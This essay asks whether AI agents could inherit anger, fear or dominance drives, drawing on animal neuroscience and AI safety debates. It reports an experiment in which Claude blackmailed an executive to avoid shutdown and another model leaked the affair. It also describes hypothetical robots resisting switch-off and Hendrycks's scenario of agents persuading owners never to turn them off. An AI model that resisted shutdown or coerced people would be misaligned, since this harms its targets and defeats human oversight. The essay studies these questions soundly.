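# Whether AI agents would inherit or avoid aggression, fear and dominance drives

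## What it would mean for a machine to be angry, afraid or domineering

People and other mammals get angry when something blocks them, fear danger and, in many species, compete for rank. Natural selection shaped the brain systems behind this behaviour. AI safety researchers disagree about whether artificial agents will come to behave in similar ways, and about how that would happen. An artificial agent is a computer system that pursues a goal over many steps and takes actions of its own, such as sending emails or running programs, whereas a plain chatbot only answers questions.

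*Agentic misalignment*, published in June 2025 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, describes a much-discussed example. Researchers put Claude Sonnet 3.6 in charge of email at a fictional firm and told it to promote American industrial competitiveness. The model learned from the emails that the firm would shut it down that afternoon and replace it with a system that had a more global outlook, and that Kyle Johnson, the executive handling the change, was having an affair. It wrote out its options, which included accepting the shutdown and asking Johnson to discuss it. Then it sent him a message that hinted it knew about the affair and warned that the next seven minutes would determine what happened.

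A person who did this would probably be frightened, and perhaps angry. The model's behaviour has at least four possible explanations. It may have something like an animal's survival drive, which arose because developers keep and copy some systems and discard others, in a process similar to natural selection. It may instead have no such drive and have reasoned that it can't promote American competitiveness if nobody is running it. Language models also learn by imitating text, so it may have been acting like the many people, and some fictional computers, who fight to stay alive in novels and news stories. Or somebody may have built the motive in. Anthropic's account gives no sign of that in Claude's case, but it would be the obvious explanation for a robot whose maker had penalised it for every scratch.

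To narrow this down, the researchers ran another version of the test in which they gave the models no goal and said that the replacement had the same priorities. Most of the models still blackmailed the executive at least occasionally. Anthropic suspected a mixture of an inherent desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning about what the company needed and suspicion of the set-up, but said it was unclear how much each contributed. The result counts against the simplest explanation based on calculation, that the models used blackmail to serve an assigned goal, but they could still have been calculating from a goal they already had.

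### Disposition, mechanism and feeling

"Fear" can mean a disposition, a mechanism or a feeling, and arguments about machines often switch between these meanings. A dog that is afraid of thunder hides whenever a storm comes. This is a disposition, a stable tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances, whatever produces it. The mechanism is the process in the dog's brain that turns the noise into hiding. Presumably the dog also feels awful. The same three meanings apply to anger and the urge to dominate.

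The question of what AI agents would inherit from us is about dispositions and the mechanisms behind them. Researchers can study both without settling whether a machine could feel anything, as they have mostly done with rats.

Scientists who study fear in animals disagree about what the word "fear" should refer to. The neuroscientist LeDoux (2014), in *Coming to terms with fear*, wanted to keep it for the conscious feeling. He had spent years studying how brains detect and respond to threats, and he regretted having called that machinery "the fear system". Part of his evidence is that when experimenters show people a threatening image too briefly for them to notice it, their bodies still respond, but they report no particular feeling. So the response doesn't need the feeling. The philosopher Scarantino, in *Are LeDoux’s survival circuits basic emotions under a different name?*, argued instead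 that words like "anger" and "fear" should refer only to states that motivate behaviour, with or without a feeling.

*The Biology of Fear* (Adolphs, 2013) defines fear as an internal state that is caused by threats and causes defensive behaviour. This definition is the easiest to apply to machines. Screaming, running away and feeling afraid are evidence of the state but are not the state itself. Fear differs from a reflex because the link between threat and response is flexible, and because the state can begin before the threat arrives and outlast it.

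Adolphs would not have approved of extending the concept of fear to machines, at least not without much more information. He thought it made no sense to attribute fear to an alien species without knowing a great deal about its environment and how it had evolved, because in his view evolution is what makes fear a real category. In some ways, a language model is less like a rat than such an alien would be. That is a good reason to claim only that an agent behaves *as if* it were afraid, and then to look for what makes it do so.

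In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues on Anthropic's interpretability team found patterns of activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotion concepts such as "afraid" or "angry", which they call emotion vectors. They use the term "functional emotions" for behaviour that such patterns help cause and that resembles what a person would do under the influence of an emotion. They state that this implies nothing about subjective experience and that the mechanism may be quite unlike the brain's. They found no emotional state that persists in the model's activity the way fear, in Adolphs's account, can outlast its trigger, although the model can get a similar effect by looking back over earlier text in the conversation. *How emotions affect LLMs*, by the Luo Lab, a Stanford neuroscience group, called it debatable whether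 any of this can teach us about biological brains.

### The difference between a drive and a means

Mechanism matters because two agents with the same disposition in ordinary conditions can behave differently in unusual ones. The most useful distinction is between a drive, which is a motive an agent pursues for its own sake, and a means, which is something the agent does only because it helps with something else.

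The computer scientist Stuart Russell has a standard example of a robot that is rewarded only for fetching coffee. He defended it in an online exchange with the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador, recorded in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Somebody might switch the robot off on the way, and the robot has a button that would disable that person first. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of being switched off is *p*. The robot's expected reward is 1 − *p* if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button. It therefore presses the button whenever *p* is above zero, without any hatred or survival instinct.

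But this kind of behaviour depends on the circumstances, as the replies to Russell show. Zador pointed out that attacking people is risky because they retaliate. If pressing the button carries an expected penalty *c*, the robot should press it only when *p* is greater than *c*. LeCun pointed out that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no more reward to protect, so its self-preservation disappears and you can turn it off.

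If the robot also earns a small reward for every hour it stays switched on, it will resist being switched off even when staying on no longer helps it fetch the coffee. This robot has a survival drive, or at least its designers have rewarded it as if they wanted one. If the robot is instead rewarded for hurting whoever got in its way, and that reward is larger than *c*, it will strike back even when the coffee has already spilled and striking back can't help. This is roughly what people mean by acting out of anger, since an angry person accepts a loss to make someone else suffer one.

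The same applies to dominance. Psychologists use the word for rank that an individual gains by force or intimidation, as opposed to prestige, which others freely grant to someone with skill or knowledge. An agent that takes over other agents' computers because it needs the processing time is using control as a means to an end. If it keeps subduing them when it already has all the processing time it could use, it looks more like it has a dominance drive.

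One way to test this is to remove the reason for the behaviour and see whether the behaviour stops. The test is decent but imperfect, partly because some goals never run out. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) describes a chess robot whose goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. There is always another game, so self-protection never stops being useful. Retaliation that harms an agent's interests now can also benefit it later if it teaches others to keep their distance. An agent can also be wrong about what serves its goal, as Anthropic's researchers suspected some of their agents were.

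A failed test is also less informative than we might like. If the agent's behaviour continues after it stops serving a purpose, pure calculation becomes a poor explanation, but a habit copied from human writing could be just as persistent as a drive that someone built in or that selection produced. To tell these apart, you have to know how the agent developed.

An experiment from the emotion research shows how hard the judgement can be. It used steering, which means adding an emotion vector to a model's activity while it runs, or subtracting one. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the same project, reports steering an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the "anger" vector in a blackmail scenario like the one above. A moderate dose made blackmail more common. At a high dose the model told the entire company about the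 affair and so lost its leverage. That looks like rage defeating its own purpose. But in the 2025 study Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did nearly the same thing without any steering. It emailed the affair to all the employees, and the reason it gave was that the scandal might wreck Johnson's credibility and so stop the shutdown. That stated reason doesn't settle whether something like anger drove it, since, as Anthropic warns, the reasoning a model writes down may not match the process that produced its behaviour.

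### How developers make a model and turn it into an agent

Developers of a language model start with pretraining, in which they adjust the model's internal numbers until it is good at predicting what text comes next in an enormous collection of documents, most of which people wrote. Pretraining gives the model no instructions about how to behave, but predicting what people write takes some grasp of their emotions and motives, because an angry customer writes a different message from a satisfied one.

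In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) had a model that had only been pretrained complete a story about Linda, who wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a senior job. David has been quietly pursuing the same job for months, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To write a story like that, the model has to represent what each of them wants and what David will do to someone who stands in his way, although nobody set out to teach it about ambition.

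In post-training, developers turn this predictor into an assistant. They train it on conversations between a user and an assistant, making helpful and accurate responses more likely and harmful ones less likely. Marks and colleagues think of the assistant as a character that the model already had the materials to play, and that post-training refines. Developers can't specify what the character should do in every situation, so where they give no guidance, the model may fall back on what it absorbed about people. In *The persona selection model*, a short version for general readers, Anthropic says that human-like behaviour appears to be the default and that the company wouldn't know how to train an assistant that didn't behave this way.

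Post-training relies heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a rule called the reward function scores the agent's actions or their results, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Some robots and game-playing programs learn entirely in this way, with no human text, so imitation of human writing cannot explain their behaviour.

A reward is not quite the same as a desire, because training strengthens whatever inside the agent happened to produce the high score. A robot that loses points for damage might come to avoid damage for its own sake, or it might only learn to avoid the staircase where it kept falling during training. When I described the coffee robots above, I ignored this difference and treated the reward as what the robot wants.

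People turn a chat model into an agent by connecting it to tools, such as an email account, and giving it standing instructions, called a system prompt. The goal of promoting American competitiveness came from a system prompt rather than from Claude's training.

The candidate explanations for the blackmail involve different stages. Copying from people happens mostly in pretraining, while a built-in drive would usually come from the reward function. Calculation happens while the agent is running and starts from whatever goal it has by then. Selection happens over a longer period than any of these, as developers and customers adopt some models and abandon others.

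### Who holds which view

In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American, LeCun and Zador argued that the worry is mostly mistaken, because AI systems never went through natural selection and so have no survival instinct to give rise to an urge to dominate. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, agrees that selection is what matters but expects it to act on AI systems too, through competition between the companies and armed forces that use them.

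Russell and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argue, without relying on evolution, that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, including staying switched on and gaining resources. This thesis is now called instrumental convergence. The word "drives" can mislead, because Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, used it for tendencies that will be present in an advanced system unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Most of these are means in the sense explained above, because the agent wants them for what they bring.

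Anthropic's interpretability researchers point to pretraining instead. They think evolution matters indirectly, because it shaped the people whose writing the models learned from. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes is more concerned with a kind of agent that nobody has built yet, which would learn from reward roughly as a brain does. He expects such an agent to have innate drives because its designers would have to write some, and its character would depend heavily on which ones they chose.

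## How neuroscience and psychology describe anger, fear and dominance

Whether a machine could inherit anger, fear or a wish to dominate depends partly on what these are in animals. Since the 1920s, researchers have known how to make a cat hiss and strike by interfering with its brain, and they can now make a mouse attack a rubber glove by shining light into its brain. They agree much less about whether this behavior counts as anger. Dominance is even harder to characterize, because it may not have its own brain system.

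### Panksepp's seven systems

The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp drew up the best-known list of the emotional systems built into mammals. He stimulated animals' brains with electricity, gave the animals drugs and damaged particular brain regions, looking for places where these interventions produced or abolished a whole pattern of emotional behaviour. His list grew from four systems in 1982 to seven in his later work (Davis and Montag, 2019, *Selected Principles of Pankseppian Affective Neuroscience*).

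| System | What it moves an animal to do |
|---|---|
| SEEKING | Explore, forage and go after things it wants |
| RAGE | Compete for resources and defend them |
| FEAR | Escape from danger and avoid it |
| LUST | Find a mate and reproduce |
| CARE | Look after its young |
| PANIC, also called GRIEF | Cry out for companions when separated from them |
| PLAY | Wrestle, chase and run about with others |

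The capitals distinguish each brain system from the everyday word. Panksepp placed all seven below the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, in older regions that vary relatively little among mammals. He thought each system had its own anatomy and chemistry.

These systems work without being taught, but experience can change both what triggers them and how people respond. Someone who disturbs a hornets' nest runs without thinking, and is afterwards nervous in similar places. Davis and Montag point out that threatened people would once have clenched their fists, but learned to reach for a sword, and later a pistol. On this view, evolution links a broad kind of situation to a broad kind of response, and experience supplies the details.

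Panksepp also held that animals feel these emotions, because they will work to turn some kinds of brain stimulation on and others off. A reader can doubt that animals feel them and still accept that the brain systems exist. The count of seven is also less certain than the table suggests. Davis and Montag, who support Panksepp's theory, write that much more research is needed to be sure how many distinct primary emotions there are.

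### RAGE, and attack without anger

In Panksepp's account, frustration, restraint and rivals for food or territory activate the RAGE system, and the animal threatens, strikes and bites. The circuit runs down from the amygdala, a cluster of cells that helps to register threats. It passes through the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain that also regulates hunger and hormones, to the periaqueductal gray (PAG), a column of cells in the midbrain.

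Falkner and Lin (2014), in *Recent advances in understanding the role of the hypothalamic circuit during aggression*, describe experiments from the 1920s in which researchers cut through cats' brains at different levels. When the cut disconnected the forebrain but left the hypothalamus attached to the regions below it, the cats hissed and struck out with their paws without provocation. This behaviour, which the researchers called "sham rage", didn't occur when they cut behind the hypothalamus instead. So the hypothalamus and the regions below it can produce the behaviour by themselves, and the forebrain seems normally to suppress it.

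Fernandez de Molina and Hunsperger later worked out the order of the circuit, also in cats. They found that they could produce rage by stimulating any of the three regions. Then they destroyed one region and stimulated another:

- Stimulating the amygdala no longer worked if they had destroyed the hypothalamus or the PAG.
- Stimulating the hypothalamus worked without the amygdala but not without the PAG.
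- Stimulating the PAG worked without either of the others.

Signals for aggression pass down through the brain to the periaqueductal gray (PAG), the lowest region in the circuit and the one that matters most. Cats with a small injury to part of the PAG no longer hissed at a dog or attacked it.

But animals also attack when they hunt, which seems to be different from attacking in anger. In his dissertation, Panksepp used electrical stimulation to produce two kinds of attack in rats. In an "affective attack", the rat attacked another rat with all the signs of anger. In a "quiet bite", it attacked a mouse as a predator would. The rats would work to turn off the stimulation that caused the affective attack and to get more of the stimulation that caused the quiet bite. Later research linked the quiet bite to SEEKING, the system for going after things.

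According to *The Role of the Lateral Hypothalamus in Violent Intraspecific Aggression*, the consensus is that areas near the middle of the hypothalamus control attacks on an animal's own species, while areas further to the side control predatory attack, at least in cats and rats. A few old experiments also produced attacks on the animal's own species by stimulating the side areas, but the effect was hard to produce and required rather strong currents.

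An attacker therefore need not be angry. A cat that kills a bird has no grievance against it. In roughly the same way, an artificial agent with nothing like RAGE could do people a great deal of harm while looking calm.

### FEAR, and a light that makes mice attack

Pain and danger activate FEAR, which makes the animal run away or freeze. Panksepp traced it through the same three regions as RAGE, but in different cells. In the mouse hypothalamus, some of the cells for fleeing and freezing lie beside the cells for attack, which long made both difficult to study. When Dayu Lin's group passed a current through the attack area of mice, the animals became defensive and sometimes broke off fights. Falkner and Lin think the current was reaching fibres from the neighbouring defence circuit.

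In *Functional identification of an aggression locus in the mouse hypothalamus* (2011), Lin, Boyle and colleagues avoided the problem by using optogenetics, a technique that makes chosen neurons respond to light. They injected male mice with viruses that carried the gene for a light-sensitive protein, aiming at the ventrolateral part of the ventromedial hypothalamus (VMHvl), a region less than a millimetre long. They also implanted an optical fibre so that they could make the cells fire with blue light.

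The researchers then added a female or a castrated male mouse to the cage. Male mice rarely attack either. With the light on, 11 of the 16 males attacked, typically within four or five seconds. Nine of those 11 attacked again in a second session one to six days later. Light had no obvious effect on eight comparison mice, four that had received only salt water and four that had taken up the gene in very few cells.

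The light made mice attack even implausible targets. Six of ten attacked a motionless, anaesthetised intruder, and all ten attacked when the experimenters moved it. Two of eight attacked an inflated glove, and six did when the glove moved. Where the virus had spread substantially into neighbouring parts of the ventromedial hypothalamus, the light caused freezing and flight instead.

To find out whether ordinary fighting depends on these cells, the team gave another 33 males a gene that let a drug silence the cells. After a dose, the mice took longer to attack and spent less time attacking, and a quarter never attacked. They balanced on a rotating rod as well as before, so the drug had not just made them clumsy. Eight days later they were as aggressive as at the start.

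Falkner and Lin suggest that stimulating the VMHvl raises a mouse's motivation to attack and that other regions handle the movements. The stimulation doesn't set off the same attack every time. A mouse alone in its cage hardly reacted to the light, apart from exploring a little more now and then. Falkner and Lin note that stimulated mice often abandon an attack when the opponent has its back to a wall, perhaps because mice prefer to bite the back. The review *Aggression Unleashed* also connects the VMHvl with "aggression-seeking", in which an animal acts to get a chance to attack, and this is good evidence of a drive.

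The evidence for clearly separate systems is weaker. In a 2014 experiment that Falkner and Lin describe, Lee and colleagues used light to stimulate only the VMHvl cells that carry a certain oestrogen receptor. Dim light made male mice mount other mice, and bright light made them attack. Lin's team found that fighting and mating mostly use different neurons, but these are mixed together in the same small area and affect one another. Light that reliably made a male attack a female before mating often failed to do so while he was mating with her, but making it four times as bright still provoked an attack in five of seven animals.

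Most of these results come from male mice. When Lee and colleagues activated the same type of cell in females, the mice mounted but did not attack. Hashikawa, Hashikawa and colleagues later did trigger attacks by activating these cells, and showed that female mice need them for normal aggression. Electrical stimulation of the hypothalamus has also produced attacks in rats, cats and monkeys, so the basic arrangement is probably widespread, though its details may differ between species.

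### Why dominance is not on the list

Panksepp considered adding social dominance to his list but decided against it because he thought the evidence was insufficient and that animals acquire dominance. They might acquire some of it through PLAY. *The Role of Nature and Nurture for Individual Differences*, a twin study of the seven systems, suggests that rough-and-tumble play teaches young mammals about hierarchies and how to cope with losing. An animal that can get angry and afraid, and that remembers who won last time, already has much of what it needs to form a dominance hierarchy.

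Zeng, Cheng and Henrich go further in *Dominance in Humans*, arguing that people have a specialised psychology for dominance, probably inherited from ancestors they share with chimpanzees and bonobos. Part of their evidence is that by 6 to 10 months, babies expect a bigger or stronger individual to get its way, though this shows only that babies can recognise dominance, not that they want it. Toddlers' behaviour is better evidence. By the age of two they form stable rank orders in their playgroups, and kicking, biting and throwing things peak between two and three, across cultures and in both sexes. Physical aggression then declines from about four or five, as children gain self-control and learn their community's rules.

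Crude dominance behaviour appears early in childhood, and much of what children learn afterwards restrains it. If they got it mainly by copying adults, one would expect it to grow with experience. Panksepp could answer that it may still be learned, because toddlers soon discover that grabbing works.

People can also gain rank without frightening anybody. In 2001, the anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White distinguished this kind of rank, prestige, from dominance. They thought prestige arose once humans began to learn a lot from one another. If you want to learn from a good hunter, it helps to be nice to him so that he lets you stay close enough to watch and copy him, whereas you would keep out of a dominant person's way.

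In *Pride, personality, and the evolutionary foundations of human social status*, Cheng, Tracy and Henrich (2010) tested whether dominance and prestige are distinct. In the first study, 191 undergraduates rated their own dominance, prestige and personality. In the second, 91 male athletes from four university teams rated their teammates, which reduces the bias from people flattering themselves. The table gives some of the correlations, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relation.

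| Trait | Dominance | Prestige |
|---|---|---|
| *Students rating themselves* | | |
| Aggression | 0.55 | −0.38 |
| Agreeableness | −0.61 | 0.27 |
| Self-esteem, leaving out narcissism | −0.16 | 0.45 |
| *Athletes whose teammates rated their rank* | | |
| Aggression, by the athlete's own account | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| Cooperativeness, rated by teammates | −0.54 | 0.33 |
| Leadership ability, rated by teammates | 0.40 | 0.73 |

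Teammates saw both dominant and prestigious athletes as capable leaders, but they saw only the prestigious ones as cooperative. Dominance and prestige were almost uncorrelated (0.03 among the students). Dominance was associated with arrogant, conceited pride, and prestige with pride in accomplishment. These are correlations among North American students, and the second study included no women, so they can't show that pride causes anyone to seek rank or that the pattern is universal.

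Some researchers doubt that dominance matters much in humans. Hunter-gatherers ridicule people who try to boss others about, and may drive them out or even kill them. Weapons and language make this fairly easy, since a few weak people can plan an ambush. When Durkee and colleagues asked people in a range of large societies what gives someone influence, the ability to harm others seemed to count for little after accounting for the ability to help. Zeng and colleagues accept that prestige often matters more than dominance, but reply that the survey's wording for "influence" brought prestige to mind, and that some translations used a word for prestige itself. They also cite a survey of ethnographic records in which coercive authority contributed to leadership in 59% of traditional societies. Zeng's co-authors are hardly neutral, since Henrich helped to invent the distinction between dominance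 and prestige and Cheng tested it, but their criticism of the wording looks fair.

Anger connects RAGE with dominance. Visible anger makes a threat believable, which Zeng and colleagues suggest improves a dominant person's bargaining position. But polite threats also work, so dominance doesn't strictly need anger.

### Testosterone and the wish to be feared

Testosterone, which people often blame for the urge to dominate, influences aggression in both humans and other animals, according to Falkner and Lin. It may act partly through the attack cells in the hypothalamus, because male brains convert some testosterone into oestrogen and many of these cells carry oestrogen receptors. Mice bred without one type of oestrogen receptor are much less aggressive. Cheng and colleagues report that an earlier study in people found that self-reported dominance and prestige relate differently to resting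 testosterone. That fits the idea that dominance and prestige are separate, but it doesn't show that testosterone makes anybody seek rank, because winning and losing could just as well change a person's hormones.

Steven Byrnes, the AI safety researcher who expects brain-like agents to have innate drives, argues that people have a reason to lead even without a special drive to do so. Whoever gets their way in a group can more easily satisfy all their other desires, whether for food or for an interesting conversation, and anyone who can plan will notice this. But he doubts that this fully explains status-seeking.

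Byrnes compares the wish to lead with the wish to avoid things. People have to learn to be careful with loaded guns, but they fear large spiders even when the spiders are harmless, which suggests that this fear is partly innate. He thinks the wish to lead also has both learned and innate sources, but he doesn't believe the genome contains a drive "to be a leader", because innate brain circuitry couldn't detect something so abstract. He proposes two simpler drives, one to feel liked or admired and one to feel feared. Prestige would satisfy the first and dominance the second, and both would tend to put a person in charge.

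This is a hypothesis, and Byrnes says he hasn't yet worked out exactly what the drives are or how the brain produces them. It matters for predicting behavior, because somebody who likes to feel feared may go on intimidating people after getting their way, and may even look for new people to frighten. Panksepp's view that animals acquire dominance isn't enough to predict whether this would happen.

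### Are the circuits emotions?

LeDoux accepts that mammals have innate circuits, which he calls defensive survival circuits, that detect danger and organise responses such as freezing, fleeing and a pounding heart. He wants to reserve the word "fear" for the conscious feeling, which he thinks is separate from these responses and arises when the brain represents its own situation as dangerous.

LeDoux therefore disagrees with Panksepp mostly about feeling, and the disagreement makes little difference to the behaviour each would predict. If LeDoux is right, an engineer who copied a rat's defensive circuits would get an agent that fled and froze like a rat, but would still not know whether the agent was afraid.

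The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett disagrees with Panksepp more deeply. In her theory of constructed emotion, the brain puts together each instance of anger or fear as it happens, rather than setting off a fixed circuit. To do this, it uses concepts the person has learned to make sense of what is going on in their body and around them. A racing heart before a speech can become fear in one person and excitement in another. Language and culture supply many of these concepts, so they help determine which emotions people have.

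Barrett's side can draw on many brain imaging studies. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis of hundreds of studies by Lindquist and colleagues, including Barrett. It found no consistent and specific match between emotions and brain regions. If anger and fear each had their own region, one region should be consistently active during anger and a different one during fear. Goldenberg and Gross also describe later work which found that the brain activity accompanying an emotion varies between people, and from one occasion to the next in the same person.

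Panksepp's supporters rely on different evidence, from animals and people who have lost their cortex. If emotions depended on sophisticated concepts, losing the cortex should severely damage them. Davis and Montag describe rats that had their cortex surgically removed soon after birth. The rats groomed and played, six of eight females raised litters successfully, and the animals still showed most components of aggressive and defensive behaviour. When Panksepp asked 16 graduate students to watch one of these rats playing with a normal rat and decide which was which, most chose wrongly.

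There is also some human evidence. Children born without a cerebral cortex smile and laugh when pleased, and arch their backs and cry when they dislike something. A man known as Patient B lost both amygdalas and much of his cortex to a brain infection. According to his wife and the researchers who observed him, he kept a full range of appropriate emotions.

This is strong evidence that much emotional behaviour doesn't need the cortex. It is weaker evidence against Barrett's view, because a rat may defend itself without a concept of anger, and a man who falls ill as an adult has already learned that concept. LeDoux can accept all of this, since he never claimed that defensive behaviour required a feeling.

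The imaging results are also limited because ordinary brain scans average over thousands of neurons at a time, so they could easily miss fine distinctions between cells. In a mouse, cells for attack sit beside cells for flight, and the attack area also contains the cells for mating. Each side may also be right about its own subject. The mouse experiments are very good evidence for innate circuits that produce attack, and the scans are decent evidence that human anger is more varied than any one circuit. Angry people may sulk or write a cold email, for example, and neither behavior much resembles an attack by a mouse.

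### What each account implies about copying

If Panksepp is right that emotions come from separate systems, an engineer building an agent on the mammalian plan could include CARE and PLAY and leave out RAGE. *Mammalian Value Systems* (Sarma and Hay, 2016) proposes drawing on his systems when specifying an AI's initial values. An agent without RAGE might still attack in the calm manner of a predator, and it might still learn to dominate, since Panksepp thought animals learn dominance too. Omitting a system may also have side effects. In male mice, the same small brain area handles both fighting and mating, and nobody knows how cleanly an engineer could separate the equivalents in a machine.

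LeDoux's account has the same implication for behaviour, because he also thinks the defensive circuits are innate. Byrnes's proposal extends this to dominance. If people who enjoy intimidating others have an innate drive to feel feared, designers could leave that drive out of an agent, though the agent would still have the ordinary reasons for wanting to get its way.

If Barrett is right, leaving out a circuit offers much less protection. Children learn from other people what anger is, what justifies it and what an angry person does next, and language models are trained on text that contains all of this. A model could learn the pattern without having anything like a hypothalamus. In Barrett's theory, though, people use their emotion concepts to interpret bodily sensations. A model has no such sensations, so what it learned might lack part of what makes up human anger. Goldenberg and Gross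 similarly think that the emotion vectors Anthropic found in Claude look more like learned representations of what emotion words mean than like emotions. They saw no sign that the vectors reorganise the model's attention or motivation as fear does in a person. But a model that knows what an angry person would do next may do it, whether or not that knowledge counts as an emotion.

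## The view that machines will lack these drives because they did not evolve

Mice have brain cells for attack and flight because ancestors with such cells left more descendants than those without. Because no AI system has an ancestry like that, several well-known scientists conclude that machines won't want to fight, protect themselves or rule over anyone unless somebody gives them the urge.

### LeCun and Zador's argument

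LeCun and Zador made the best-known case for this view in their 2019 article in Scientific American. It has roughly four steps:

1. Intelligence is the ability to gain knowledge and skills and use them to reach a goal. It doesn't supply the goal.
2. Animals got their basic goals, surviving and reproducing, from natural selection, which built them into the nervous system as instincts.
3. AI systems haven't gone through natural selection, so they had no need to develop a survival instinct.
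4. Their intelligence can therefore serve whatever goals people choose, and they won't decide by themselves to take over.

LeCun and Zador also explain why so many people expect intelligent machines to seek dominance. Intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain rank, so we tend to associate it with dominance. But intelligence, like horns, can help an animal win a contest without making it want one.

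LeCun and Zador draw their evidence from elephants and orangutans. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups with no clear dominance hierarchy, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance, though males sometimes fight over them. Male and female elephants are presumably about equally intelligent, so something other than intelligence must explain the difference between them, and LeCun and Zador suggest it is testosterone.

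Animals such as female elephants are good evidence that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate. They are weaker evidence about the role of evolution, because they evolved too. Natural selection has produced both animals that fight for rank and animals that rarely do, depending on what they had to compete for. So it matters a good deal whether AI systems will have to compete for anything.

The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a similar argument in his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He thinks people who fear an AI takeover confuse being intelligent with wanting something. The two go together in humans because our intelligence evolved through competition, but engineers have no reason to combine them. In a 2015 essay for the website Edge, he accused such people of projecting the psychology of alpha males onto machines, and cited women as evidence that high intelligence doesn't require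 an urge to dominate. Women are not a great example, since they also compete for status and two-year-old girls kick and bite much as boys do. But Pinker only needs to show that intelligence can exist without a wish to dominate, and one highly intelligent person who lacks that wish would be enough. *Instrumental succession*, a recent paper on the gradual transfer of agency to AI, also attributes many of the differences between humans and AIs to humans having evolved while engineers made AIs.

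### Heylighen on things that maintain themselves

LeCun and Zador say little about why evolution gives animals drives. Heylighen (2026) gives a fuller account in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, starting from the fact that a living thing has to keep rebuilding itself. It takes in food, turns it into new cells and gets rid of the waste, and it dies if this process stops. Biologists call this process autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self-production". Unlike a river that is running dry, a thirsty animal will walk a long way to find water.

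Natural selection eliminated organisms that were bad at keeping themselves alive. The survivors have internal mechanisms that steer them away from harm before it can kill them. An animal that spits out bitter berries, for example, is less likely to poison itself. The psychologist Donald Campbell called these mechanisms "vicarious selectors", because they reject bad actions in place of natural selection. Pain and fear work the same way. Heylighen thinks that competition for scarce resources also produced dominance hierarchies in social animals and the desire for wealth and power in people.

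A language model doesn't maintain itself. It produces answers for people, and data centre staff keep it running. If the electricity failed, the model would stop and do nothing to restore power.

Heylighen accepts that a sort of selection acts on AI. People keep using the systems they find useful, and training strengthens the responses they like. But this favours systems that please their users, so he expects AI to be submissive rather than domineering. He worries more about chatbots that agree with people's delusions, and he mentions users who became psychotic or killed themselves after a chatbot encouraged them.

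### From "no evolved drive" to "no such behaviour"

LeCun, Zador, Pinker and Heylighen are right that machines don't share our evolutionary history. But the lack of an evolved survival instinct doesn't imply that a machine won't act to survive, because evolution isn't the only source of such behaviour. A robot vacuum cleaner returns to its charger when the battery runs low because somebody programmed it to. An agent might also protect itself because doing so serves some other goal, or because it learned from human writing that people protect themselves.

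Heylighen himself describes such a case. An AI's user is about to lose their job, and to help, the AI looks for incriminating information about the user's boss and uses it for blackmail. He regards this as a problem that better safety training can prevent, and perhaps it can. But the AI in his example needs no evolved drive to commit blackmail. If the AI's own position were at risk instead of the user's, the case would closely resemble the experiment in which Claude, which also did not evolve, threatened Kyle Johnson.

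The claim about the power cut also fits a chatbot, which can't do anything about one, better than an agent that controls email accounts and servers. Such an agent could take steps to keep itself running if something gave it a reason to.

Defenders of the view can make a weaker claim, that machines may show the behaviour but lack the drive. The philosopher Boudry takes roughly this position in *What Does AI Want?*. He says that evolved creatures have a deep urge to stay alive and goals that they can't bargain away and that stay the same across situations, whereas the "goals" of computer systems are narrow and depend on the context. He thinks a language model's deception is only an appearance, like a chatbot's declaration of love, because nothing about the model's future depends on whether the deception succeeds.

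If Boudry is right, the behaviour should be easier to eliminate, because changing the context could be enough to stop it. The blackmail would still harm its target, though, and Boudry accepts that imitation of deceptive humans can be worrying enough.

### Hendrycks's challenge

Hendrycks objects to an earlier step. He agrees that natural selection is a source of selfishness, but he argues that AI systems will go through it too. He relies on three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970. Wherever all three hold, natural selection takes place, whatever the things being selected are made of:

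- *Variation.* The members of a population differ. Companies build different AI systems, and their customers give them different goals and rules.
- *Differential fitness.* Some variants survive and multiply more than others. Firms keep the agents that make them money and drop the rest.
- *Heredity.* New members resemble the ones they came from. Developers reuse what worked in the last model and copy what worked for their rivals.

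Hendrycks tells a story about how selfish systems could spread under these conditions. One company instructs its agent never to break the law, while a less responsible company tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent can do everything the first can, plus some profitable things that are illegal, so it will tend to do better and other companies will copy it. Meanwhile, people stop checking the agents' work because checking is slow and nothing has gone wrong for months. Agents that persuade their owners never to switch them off stay in use for longer.

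In Hendrycks's account, selfish AI emerges even though nobody wants it. One careful developer can't do much to prevent this, because agents from less careful developers will outcompete its own. Hendrycks also expects this to happen quickly, because evolutionary change depends on the number of generations, and a generation of AI systems might one day last minutes.

Natural selection sometimes favours kindness. Animals help relatives, who share their genes, and partners who can return the favour. Hendrycks doubts that either reason for kindness would protect people from AI systems much more capable than themselves. We wouldn't be their relatives and might have little to offer in return.

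"Selfish" has an unusual meaning in this argument. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, applies the word to any trait that expands AIs' influence at people's expense. An AI that helps engineers build cleverer systems that are harder to understand counts as selfish, even if it wants nothing for itself. So even if Hendrycks is right, he has given a reason to expect agents that gain and keep control, but no particular reason to expect rage.

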